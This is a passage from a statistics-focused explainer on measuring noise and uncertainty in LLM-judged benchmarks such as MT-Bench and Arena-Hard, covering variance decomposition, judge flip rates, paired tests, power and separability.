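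Yang, Hou and Yang also let two judges debate for up to three rounds before deciding. The small Qwen3-4B gained 24 points when it debated with GLM-5.1, reaching 89.7 percent. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0 percent alone, so the debate had no advantage over using the better judge. The size of the gain is uncertain because the software counted some unreadable replies as votes for the first answer and kept no record of them.

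In Han and Kim's study, a majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78 with the voters' ranking, worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone but better than the other three. Without human votes, an evaluator wouldn't know that Haiku was a good choice and Luna a bad one, so a panel helps guard against choosing a poor judge. It works best when its members come from different companies and are unrelated to the systems being compared, and when each judge's ranking is published next to the combined one. If the judges disagree about which of two systems is better, readers can then see that the result depends on which judges were on the panel.

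## Why repeating an evaluation changes the score

Repeating an evaluation can change its score even if the judge model, the prompt and the questions stay the same. The judge may rate the same answer 8 in one run and 7 in the next, which is judge noise. The system may also write a better or worse answer than before, which is generation noise. The score also depends on which questions were chosen, because another 80 questions of the same kind would suit some systems better and others worse, which is question noise.

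### Splitting the variance

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates question noise from generation noise with the law of total variance. For a system's score on a randomly drawn question,

total variance = variance of the question averages + average variance within a question

A question average is the mean score the system would get if it answered that question many times. These averages vary widely if some questions are much harder for the system than others. The variance within a question is large if the system's answers to it differ in quality.

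Question noise is easy to overlook because rerunning a benchmark never reveals it. In an example from Wang, one model gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and another gets 52, and both always give the same answers. Every rerun shows the same two-question lead. But if a model has a 50% chance of answering a newly drawn question correctly, its total has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Question noise is irrelevant only when these particular questions are all that matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions.

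A judged evaluation needs a third term. With n questions, m answers per question and r judge runs per answer, the variance of the average score is

variance = Q/n + G/(n × m) + J/(n × m × r)

Here Q is the variance of the question averages, G the variance between answers to the same question, and J the variance between judge runs on the same answer. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average. Rejudging the same answers reduces only the J term. Collecting and judging new answers to the same questions reduces the G and J terms, and adding questions reduces all three.

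### A worked example

Suppose a system answers 80 single-turn questions and a judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, with Q = 0.60, G = 0.10 and J = 0.36. At this J, ratings of the same answer typically vary by 0.6 points, about as much as *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports for two small judges. Q and G are invented, but close to the values that *CyclicJudge* gives for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench. The table shows four designs, with the variance terms in thousandths.

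| Design | Judgments | Question term | Generation term | Judge term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 questions, 1 answer, 1 judge run | 80 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 0.115 |
| 80 questions, 1 answer, 10 judge runs | 800 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.096 |
| 80 questions, 10 answers, 1 judge run each | 800 | 7.5 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.090 |
| 800 questions, 1 answer, 1 judge run | 800 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.036 |

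Judging each of the 80 answers ten times instead of once lowers the standard error by only a sixth. Judging one answer to each of 800 questions takes the same number of judgments and lowers it by more than two thirds, but someone first has to write 720 more good questions.

If the evaluator repeats the basic design with the same 80 questions but new answers, the question term stays fixed and the other two change. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.00575), or about 0.11 points.

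The size of each variance term depends on the systems and the task. On MT-Bench, *CyclicJudge* reports a generation variance of 0.27 for the small model Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.08 for GPT-5.2. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, generation variance was too small to detect. Question variance was larger for all four models, between 0.39 and 1.53.

Generating new answers can change a score more than regrading the same answers. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), each system answered every question three times, and a panel of three judges graded each answer three times. New answers moved the scores 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as regrading did, so extra answers were more useful than extra judge runs. Majority voting within the panel had presumably already reduced the variation from regrading.

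### Errors that more questions don't reduce

The formula above leaves out how strict the judge is. A judge that rates every answer half a point too low will do so on 80 questions and on 8,000. *CyclicJudge* adds a term for an evaluator who picks K judges at random from a pool of P:

extra variance = (S / K) × (P − K) / (P − 1)

S is the variance of the judges' average offsets from the whole pool's mean, and the number of questions doesn't appear in this term. With one judge from a pool of five, this term made up more than 94 percent of the variance in every system's MT-Bench score.

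That share overstates the danger for rankings. When one judge scores all the systems, any strictness that affects them equally cancels out of the comparison, but uneven strictness still changes the gaps between them. GPT-5.2 finished 0.76 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but 0.25 points behind when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge.

Scoring more answers did not solve this problem. With one randomly chosen judge, the top system differed from the one ranked first by the full panel of five about half the time, whether the judge scored 5 answers per question or 50. When the five judges took turns, at the same cost, the top systems differed 20 percent of the time with 5 answers and 0.2 percent with 50. Because the panel's average was the standard, this test cannot detect a bias that all five judges share.

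A margin of error that covers only the choice of questions can be badly misleading, because it leaves out error from the choice of judge and prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested such margins on ratings of political ideology. Intervals meant to contain the target value 95 percent of the time did so only 49 percent of the time. More data makes this worse, because the interval narrows while the error from the judge and prompt stays the same size.

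### How often a judge changes its verdict

To measure judge noise directly, a researcher can repeat an identical comparison many times and calculate the flip rate:

flip rate = 1 − (number of runs with the most common verdict) / (number of runs)

If a judge prefers answer A in 35 of 50 runs, prefers B in 12 and calls a tie in 3, the flip rate is 1 − 35/50 = 30 percent.

For *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The flip rate averaged 13.6 percent, but it exceeded 20 percent on 28 percent of the questions and reached 56 percent on one reasoning question. The rate can exceed 50 percent because a judge can also call a tie.

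Yagubyan understates the instability by interpreting the mean flip rate of 13.6 percent as one verdict in seven changing on a rerun. The flip rate compares a run with the most common verdict, but two ordinary runs can disagree more often because either may differ from that verdict. If ties are rare, a mean flip rate of 13.6 percent implies that two runs disagree between 14 and 24 percent of the time.

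These numbers come from a deliberately hard test, in which Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers and used two small OpenAI models as judges. Even so, the median flip rate was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, and about three in ten questions got the same verdict every time. Judges should be more stable on the many easy pairs in MT-Bench. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the flips probably reflect position bias rather than chance.

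Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict helps, but with diminishing returns. One run matched the majority of all 50 runs 87 percent of the time, three runs matched it 90 percent of the time, and eleven were needed for 95 percent. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90 percent took 15 runs, because a weak preference takes more runs to show up reliably in the majority. If a judge picks A in 70 percent of runs, a majority of eleven runs picks A 92 percent of the time, but this drops to 75 percent if the judge picks A in only 60 percent of runs.

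Most of the extra runs therefore go to near-ties, where the choice of winner matters least. For a win rate, averaging the runs makes more sense than taking a majority vote, because a 60 percent preference then counts as 0.6 instead of a full win. More runs show only which answer this judge usually prefers, and that answer may still be the worse one.

### Winners with almost equal scores

Yagubyan also had the judges score every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The mean scores of the two answers to a question differed on average by only 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, yet both judges usually named a winner when they compared the answers directly. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise comparison amplifies differences that don't exist.

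A more ordinary explanation is that both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10. This leaves little room for scores to reflect a slight preference, though a slight preference is enough to decide a pairwise comparison.

The score gaps are also larger than chance would produce. If ratings of one answer have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two averages of 50 ratings has a standard error of 0.6 × √(2/50) = 0.12, so two equally good answers would differ by about 0.1 on average. Yagubyan's significance test found no difference, but it compared the two sets of answers across all questions, so higher scores for one set on some questions could cancel out higher scores for the other set on other questions.

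The finding shows that a single rating or verdict provides little information. A single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the average gap. In a pairwise comparison, the judge may really prefer the winning answer, but because of a difference that no user would notice.

### Temperature zero

Language models normally pick each word at random, according to probabilities they calculate from the text so far. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so identical requests should in theory produce identical verdicts.

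Judge models can still change their verdicts between runs at temperature zero. In Yagubyan's study, that setting lowered GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 percent, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was still 50 percent. If Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers in this test too, a deterministic judge that always chose the first answer would also have a flip rate of about 50 percent.

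*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by keeping the order fixed. Four judges at temperature zero each evaluated the same stored answers from ten systems ten times. The table shows how often two runs disagreed. For MT-Bench, two runs disagree when they differ on which of two systems scored higher on a first-turn question, or on whether the two tied.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
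|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

The noise was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5 percent of comparisons. On the rest, two runs gave different verdicts about 40 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement rates may be too low, because the hosting service could have returned stored replies instead of running the judge again.

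The changes probably come from how companies run large models, which process requests from many users together in batches that vary from moment to moment. The batch can affect the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because computers round numbers, a different order can change the last digits of a result. When two possible next words are almost equally probable, that tiny difference can change which one the judge picks, and the rest of its explanation then follows from a different word. Many large models also send each piece of text through only some parts of the network, and the other requests in a batch can affect which parts are used. Ayyagari considers these mechanisms likely but didn't test them.

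Setting the temperature to zero can also hide a judge's uncertainty without removing it. Messing notes that when a model always takes the most probable word, its output doesn't show how close the alternatives were. A judge that would otherwise choose A 51 percent of the time can choose A in every run, just like a judge that would choose it 99 percent of the time.

Wang observed a related effect in systems answering questions about computer code. At a temperature of 0.8, generation noise was larger than question noise. At 0.2, question noise was larger, but the total was about the same. When answers are scored as right or wrong, a system with accuracy p has a total variance of p(1 − p) at any temperature. If the system solves a question half the time at a high temperature, it may always solve it or always fail at a low one, so generation noise becomes question noise. Lowering the temperature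 therefore makes reruns more alike, but it doesn't make the score a better estimate of performance on new questions.

### Stable averages from unstable verdicts

A judge can change many individual verdicts and barely change the overall score, because changes in opposite directions cancel. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same Arena-Hard answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo three times at temperature zero. The scores were 22.75, 22.93 and 23.05, a range of 0.3 points. This is much smaller than the published margin of error for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, which was more than 2 points in either direction.

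A rough calculation with Ayyagari's results gives a similar result. If every verdict is a win or a loss and two runs disagree on 4.94 percent of 500 comparisons, the variance from judge noise is 0.0494/2, or 0.0247, per comparison. This gives the win rate a standard deviation of √(0.0247/500), or 0.7 percentage points. The total standard error for a win rate near 50 percent is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. Judge noise therefore contributes about a tenth of the variance, and most of the rest comes from the questions.

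Whether 0.7 points matters depends on how close the systems are. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five each contained the same systems in all ten runs, but Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B were so close that their order reversed in four runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three differed in more than half of run pairs. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never changed a verdict, produced a different top five in at least 36 percent of run pairs, because two systems were nearly tied for fifth place.

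Both studies reused stored answers. If the systems had written new ones, generation noise would have moved the scores further.

### Repeatable judges with strong biases

A highly repeatable judge has little noise but can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues repeated each comparison three to five times at temperature zero and measured how consistent each judge's verdicts were. The average on MT-Bench was 0.943, where 1 means perfect repeatability. Qwen 3 8B reached 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.988, yet these two judges had the strongest position bias in the study.

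A judge that always picks the first answer would score a perfect 1 for repeatability without reading either text, so high repeatability doesn't show that a judge is accurate. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B had a kappa of only 0.29, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was nearly as repeatable at 0.978, had a kappa of 0.84.

### Judges that change over time

The calculations so far assume that every run uses the same judge. But companies that host models can replace or adjust them, and Norman and colleagues warn that this sometimes happens without notice. They did not retest their judges later, so their figures describe the models as the companies ran them in spring 2026.

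In Ayyagari's study, changing the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score for the same MT-Bench answers from 8.33 to 7.64. On Arena-Hard, the two versions ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of systems in opposite orders. Anthropic openly released these as different models, but an evaluator whose software switched automatically from one to the other could mistake the lower scores for a decline in the systems being tested. Ayyagari had also planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable on the hosting service during the study. Once a provider withdraws a judge model, nobody outside the company can repeat an evaluation that used it.

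Evidence of unannounced changes is weaker. Siegel (2025), in *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals*, reports that when the data company Scale AI tested a chatbot for students, identical tests gave results that differed by 10 to 15 percent from one day to the next. This happened with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Siegel attributes the differences to both changes by the providers and batching, but the post gives no sample sizes and doesn't separate the two causes. A lasting shift in scores would suggest that the judge had changed, while scores that move up and down could be ordinary noise.

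Scale AI reduced the variance by at least half by combining three judges with differently worded versions of the same prompt. But averaging three independent judgments would reduce the variance from ordinary judge noise by two thirds even if the providers had changed nothing, so the reduction doesn't show whether provider changes caused the variance.

Regular checks can detect a lasting change. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* describes how engineers labelled a sample of outputs by hand every few weeks and adjusted the prompt or replaced the judge when its verdicts differed from theirs. An evaluator can also check without new labels by storing a fixed set of old answers and having the judge score them again before each new evaluation. Since the answers are the same, a shift in scores well beyond the judge's usual noise must come from the judge or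 the software around it. Running an openly available model on the evaluator's own computers avoids changes by a provider, as long as the evaluator keeps the same model files and software.

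## How to read a small difference between two systems

Two equally good systems could easily differ by about a tenth of a point on MT-Bench because of noise from the questions, the answers and the judge. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published scores for ten models without margins of error, and some of the gaps were about that small. LLaMA-7B scored 2.74 and the larger LLaMA-13B scored 2.61. Three versions of Vicuna-7B scored 5.95, 6.00 and 6.04, although the second was trained on 77 times as much text as the first. These gaps don't establish that the smaller LLaMA is the better assistant or that most of Vicuna's training text was nearly useless. To interpret them, the reader first needs to know how large a gap chance can produce.

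### The standard error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A system's score is then an estimate of its average on the whole pool. For n independent questions, the standard error of that estimate is

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, or roughly how far a typical score lies from the mean. One answer per question is enough for this calculation, because the spread of the scores already includes variation from the answers and the judge.

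MT-Bench produces 160 ratings, but they aren't independent because each follow-up builds on the first answer. A system that misreads the first request will often get two low ratings. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which treats related questions as a group. Every MT-Bench question has exactly two turns, so an evaluator can average the two ratings and calculate the standard error from the 80 averages.

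If the ratings for the two turns have a correlation of ρ, treating them as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the correct standard error is 22 percent larger. The underestimate can be much worse with bigger groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

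If the question averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of an MT-Bench score is 1.5/√80, or 0.17 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.33 points, in each direction. For the Vicuna-7B version that scored 6.00, the interval runs from 5.67 to 6.33, and the scores of the other two versions lie well inside it.

### Paired analysis

The simplest way to compare systems X and Y is to combine their standard errors:

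SE of the gap = √(SE_X² + SE_Y²) = √(0.17² + 0.17²) = 0.24

A gap is conventionally called statistically significant if two equally good systems would show one at least that large in no more than 5 percent of tests. To meet that threshold here, the gap must exceed 0.46 points, or 1.96 standard errors.

This unpaired analysis suits systems that answered different questions. On MT-Bench, both systems answer the same questions, some of which are hard for nearly every system. Paired analysis removes this shared difficulty by using only the difference between the two systems' scores on each question. The table shows invented averages for five questions.

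| Question | X | Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 7.6 | 7.1 | 0.5 |

Each system's scores vary widely, mostly because both do badly on question 3. The unpaired standard error of the gap is 1.49 points, so a lead of 0.5 looks meaningless. The question-by-question differences between the systems vary much less, and the standard error of their mean is 0.16. Differences in real evaluations are rarely this regular, so pairing usually helps less than it does here.

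If both systems have the same spread s, and their scores have a correlation of r across questions, the paired standard error is

SE of the gap = s × √(2(1 − r) / n)

With s = 1.5 and r = 0.5, the standard error is 0.17 points, and the gap needed for significance falls from 0.46 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Across many benchmarks where answers are marked right or wrong, Wang found that the variance of the difference between two systems is usually close to the variance of one system's score, as a correlation of 0.5 implies, but ratings from a judge model may behave differently.

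### The 2023 gaps

The table applies both methods to scores from 2023, still assuming a spread of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5. A gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

| Comparison | Gap | Standard errors, unpaired | Standard errors, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Highest and lowest Vicuna-7B | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Vicuna-13B and Vicuna-7B, same training text | 0.39 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
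| Lowest Vicuna-7B and Alpaca-7B | 1.41 | 5.9 | 8.4 |

The order of the two LLaMA models could easily be due to chance. If they were equally good, a paired test would still show a gap this large about 44 percent of the time. Vicuna's lead over Alpaca is far too large to be chance. The larger Vicuna model's lead over the smaller one is significant only in the paired analysis.

The Vicuna-7B scores don't show that the extra training text was useless, either. The version trained on the most text scored 0.05 points above the one trained on the least, with a 95 percent interval of −0.28 to +0.38 for the difference, so the test could have missed a gain of a third of a point.

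Anyone who wants to claim that two systems are equally good should first decide how large a difference would matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model's behaviour has changed, sets limits on the acceptable difference in advance. If the limit is 0.3 points, the usual equivalence test requires the 90 percent interval for the difference to lie entirely between −0.3 and +0.3. For these two Vicuna models the interval runs from −0.23 to +0.33, so the claim narrowly fails.

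### How many questions a small gap needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If one system is really 0.33 points better, its measured lead will fall below the 0.33-point threshold about half the time, so an 80-question test has only about 50 percent power to detect that difference. For 80 percent power, the real difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 0.47 points.

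The same reasoning gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference d:

n = (2.8 × s × √(2(1 − r)) / d)²

For a real difference of d = 0.1 points, the formula gives (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.1)², or about 1,760 questions, 22 times as many as MT-Bench has. With 80 questions, a difference that small would reach significance only about 9 percent of the time. Every significant result would show a gap of at least 0.33 points, more than three times the real one, and about one in 17 would favour the wrong system.

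The assumed spread of 1.5 matters a great deal. The table shows how the results change with it, keeping the correlation at 0.5.

| Spread per question | Standard error of one score | Significant gap, unpaired | Significant gap, paired | Questions to detect 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 780 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 1,760 |
| 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 3,140 |

*CyclicJudge* reports question variances for recent models on MT-Bench that correspond to spreads of about 0.6 to 1.2 points, before adding noise from answers and judge runs. A spread of 1.5 is therefore probably cautious for current systems. AIMS's database entry *MT-Bench* describes GPT-4's published ratings of 34 older chat models on all 80 conversations. Anyone comparing two of these models can subtract their ratings question by question and calculate the standard deviation of the differences, instead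 of relying on both assumptions. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for this kind of analysis, including paired and clustered scores.

Pairing also makes extra answers more useful. In the earlier worked example, ten answers per question, each judged once, lowered the standard error of a single system's score only from 0.115 to 0.090. Suppose two such systems score low on mostly the same questions, with a correlation of 0.8 between their question averages. Pairing cancels most of the question noise but not the noise from answers and judge runs, which extra answers reduce. Ten answers per question then lower the standard error of the gap from 0.120 to 0.064, almost by half.

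Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 12 percentage points for significance, while a paired one needs 8. A paired comparison that also averages over many answers needs 2 to 4 points.

When new questions are available, adding them is still better than running more comparisons on the same questions. Gao and colleagues fixed the number of judge calls and found that rankings matched human preference better when the evaluation used more questions with fewer comparisons on each.

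### Overlapping intervals and the bootstrap

Leaderboards often print a confidence interval beside each score. Two systems can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the common practice of treating overlap as a tie can miss real differences. If each interval extends 0.33 points on either side of the score, two intervals overlap until the scores are 0.66 points apart, but a difference of 0.46 is significant in the unpaired test and 0.33 in the paired test. Intervals that don't overlap are still good evidence of a difference.

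The margin of error depends on which two systems are being compared, so a single interval for each system is not enough. Wang points out that the difference between two similar systems may be known precisely even though both differ from a third in unpredictable ways. A developer who cares about a particular comparison should therefore calculate the interval for that difference.

Many benchmarks use the bootstrap to calculate their intervals. This method imitates drawing new questions by reusing the old ones. For MT-Bench, a program draws 80 questions at random from the original 80, allowing repeats, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the gap between the systems on this set and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of these gaps.

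The resampling program must draw whole questions, keeping both turns and both systems' ratings together. Drawing individual ratings would lose the pairing between the systems and treat the two turns as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument* likewise resamples questions together with all their paraphrases.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, because the formula gives essentially the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for results with no simple formula, such as Bradley-Terry strengths. LMSYS used 100 bootstrap rounds for the first Arena-Hard leaderboard. With so few rounds, only two or three values lie beyond each end of a 95 percent interval, so the published endpoints are somewhat random.

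### Small samples and many comparisons

Each MT-Bench category has only ten questions, too few to estimate the spread reliably. Statisticians allow for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution, which is 2.26 for ten questions and 1.99 for 80. Under the same assumptions as before, a paired gap in one category must exceed about 1.1 points to be significant. A reported gain of 0.6 in reasoning is therefore usually very weak evidence that a new model has improved.

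The standard error formula fails at the end of the scale. If a system scores 10 on all ten extraction questions, its standard deviation and standard error are both zero, which would mean that it could never score a 9 on another extraction question.

The number of independent questions is also uncertain. MT-Bench covers eight kinds of tasks, and a system that is good at math gains on all ten math questions. The right count is 80 for conclusions about these eight categories, but for conclusions about chat in general, including kinds of tasks that MT-Bench leaves out, the categories are arguably the clusters, and there are only eight. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors and the clustered bootstrap both understate uncertainty when there are few clusters.

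Comparing many systems also produces false positives. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and if all 20 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would still show a significant difference in about nine or ten of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for a paired MT-Bench gap from 0.33 to 0.61 points. This is stricter than necessary when the tests are related, but it gives an idea of how much evidence is needed for a difference found by searching a leaderboard.

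Developers face the same problem when they save ten versions of a model during training and report the best. Even if all ten were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 0.18 points above their mean. The versions may be more alike than a correlation of 0.5 implies, which would make this figure smaller. The safest remedy is to choose the version on one set of questions and report its score on another.

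### What benchmarks could separate in 2024

In April 2024, LMSYS tested how well several benchmarks distinguished 20 leading systems. It measured separability, the share of the 190 pairs of systems whose 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap.

| Benchmark | Separability | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Agreement on pairs the voters separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 0.91 | 26.1% |
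| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 83.2% | 0.91 | 81.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 0.94 | 89.1% |

MT-Bench separated only about 43 pairs of systems, compared with 166 for Arena-Hard. The overlap rule is strict, so a paired test would have separated more, but the same rule applied to every benchmark.

MT-Bench's rank correlation of 0.91 did not show this. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores and ignores their uncertainty. It also gives little weight to mistakes between neighbours, because most of the possible disagreement in a long ranking is between systems that are far apart. Suppose a benchmark correctly sorts 20 systems into five groups of four, from best to worst, but reverses the order within each group. Its rank correlation is still 0.92, even though it gets every comparison within a group wrong.

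The last column of the table takes uncertainty into account. For each pair of systems that the Chatbot Arena votes clearly separated, a benchmark gets +1 if it confidently ranks them in the voters' order, −1 if it confidently ranks them in the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate them. MT-Bench scored only 26.1 percent because it couldn't separate most pairs. When it did separate two systems, it almost always ranked them in the voters' order.

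Arena-Hard has about six times as many prompts as MT-Bench, which alone would make its intervals 2.5 times narrower. LMSYS also credits its harder prompts, and Li and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Separability was 86.7 percent with 250 prompts selected for quality and 75.6 percent with 250 random ones. Even the random prompts had far higher separability than MT-Bench, so the number of prompts and the use of direct comparisons probably explain more of MT-Bench's low separability than prompt difficulty does.

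Selection affected agreement with voters much more, which was 88.6 percent for the selected prompts and 36.4 percent for the random ones. A benchmark can separate systems well and still rank them wrongly. If the voters separated about as many pairs as in the main test, scores on the random prompts must have reversed the voters' order with statistical confidence on at least a sixth of those pairs.

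LMSYS calculated a Brier score, which measures how far a benchmark's predicted probabilities are from actual outcomes and penalizes confident mistakes most, so lower is better. Arena-Hard scored 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. MT-Bench's uncertain predictions therefore did slightly better than AlpacaEval's more confident ones.

### Scores near the ceiling

These results come from systems that have long been replaced. MT-Bench has even less room to distinguish current systems, since frontier models now score above 9 out of 10.

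A question on which both systems score 10 doesn't show which is better. Suppose both score 10 on 60 of the 80 questions, and on the other 20 one system leads by an average of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2. The overall lead is 0.25 points, about two standard errors. If all 80 questions had been as difficult as those 20, the lead would be 1 point, about 4.5 standard errors. The 60 easy questions make the test more expensive to run but add hardly any information.

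The 10-point ceiling also affects what a gap means. The 0.2 points between scores of 9.5 and 9.7 are two fifths of what the weaker system lost, but the 0.2 points between 5.5 and 5.7 are less than a twentieth. A fixed rule such as "ignore anything below 0.3" can therefore lead readers to dismiss a real difference between two excellent systems, though the ratings may also be too coarse to measure it.

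Judges that give nearly everything the same score create a similar problem lower on the scale. Gao and colleagues found this when they used several smaller open models as judges. When Llama 3.1 70B scored answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, the ranking of systems by mean score had a correlation of only 0.56 with the Chatbot Arena ranking. Converting the same scores into wins and losses on each question raised the correlation to 0.88, because a consistent lead of a fraction of a point then counted as a win. But with Mixtral 8x7B as the judge and Arena-Hard's prompts, the conversion lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.27.

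Pairwise benchmarks reach a ceiling when every system beats the baseline and a floor when none does. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems of different quality that both lose every comparison with a much stronger baseline. Both get a win rate of zero, so their scores don't show which is better.

To test the effect of the baseline, one study used 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena to rank systems only by their results against a single opponent. Kendall's tau with the official ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the opponent. It was lowest when the opponent was the GPT-4 preview that AlpacaEval uses as its baseline. In these human votes, a baseline generally worked best for systems near its own level, but this pattern was much less clear when a judge model replaced the voters.

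### Closely matched systems

Researchers usually validate a benchmark on a wide range of systems and then use it to compare similar ones. Gao and colleagues found that benchmarks agree much less with Chatbot Arena voters when the systems are similar. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, Kendall's tau with the voters' ranking fell by about 0.25 when they considered only pairs of systems within about 40 Arena rating points of each other. A 40-point lead means voters prefer the stronger system in about 56 percent of comparisons. Nearly all the benchmarks they built showed a sharp decline.

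Xu and colleagues grouped pairs by the gap in benchmark scores, which is more useful for a reader who sees only the scores. The table gives their results for MT-Bench. The last column gives the share of pairs that MT-Bench and the voters ranked in the same order, calculated from tau and ignoring ties.

| Pairs included | Kendall's tau | Same order as the voters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 | 89% |
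| Gap below 1.0 | 0.58 | 79% |
| Gap below 0.5 | 0.35 | 67% |
| Gap below 0.3 | 0.22 | 61% |

According to Xu and colleagues, papers typically report improvements of about 0.5 points on MT-Bench. In that range, voters preferred the higher-scoring system in only about two thirds of pairs. Other benchmarks agreed with voters less often for improvements of typical size. For gaps below 2 points, tau was 0.20 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.21 on Arena-Hard, which means voters preferred the higher-scoring system in about 60 percent of pairs.

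Chance explains some of this, but probably not all. If question noise were the only source of error, with a standard error of 0.17 and real gaps of all small sizes about equally common, the right system would lead in nearly 80 percent of pairs with gaps below 0.3. The observed share was 61 percent. This comparison is rough, because there may be few close pairs and Chatbot Arena's own ranking is uncertain for systems of similar quality. However, Gao and colleagues found a decline even on pairs that the votes clearly separated. Judges and voters evidently prefer different things in some answers, and this matters most when two systems are otherwise almost equal.

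Using several baselines may help. WildBench, a benchmark with 1,024 real user requests, compares each system with three baselines of different strengths. For gaps below 2 points, Xu and colleagues found a tau of 0.46 for the combined score, while none of the three baselines alone gave a tau above zero. But the combined score requires three times as many comparisons. When Xu and colleagues spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several baselines, the results did not consistently improve.

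These studies used judges from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges can do much better on similar systems, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did in Han and Kim's study, but not all do.

### When a precise gap is still wrong

Significance tests deal only with chance. A measured gap has three parts:

measured gap = real difference + difference in judge bias + chance

Adding questions reduces random error but not the judge's bias. Suppose two systems are equally good, but one writes longer answers and the judge's bias toward length adds 0.2 points to its score. With 80 questions, this false lead is 1.2 standard errors and usually won't be statistically significant. With 1,760 questions, the standard error is 0.036 and the same lead is more than five standard errors. The larger test would almost always lead to the wrong conclusion that the system with longer answers is better, on apparently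 overwhelming evidence.

An LMSYS experiment shows that a significant gap can come from style. LMSYS ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on Arena-Hard with its normal settings and again with an instruction to explain things in as much detail as possible. The instruction raised its score from 23.2 to 29.9 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and from 28.0 to 40.8 with Claude 3 Opus. The normal score had a margin of error of about 2 points. An instruction to be "chatty" also made the answers longer but raised the scores by less than 1 point, so length alone doesn't explain the larger gains. Users may also find the detailed answers more helpful, but the test doesn't measure how much of the gain they would notice.

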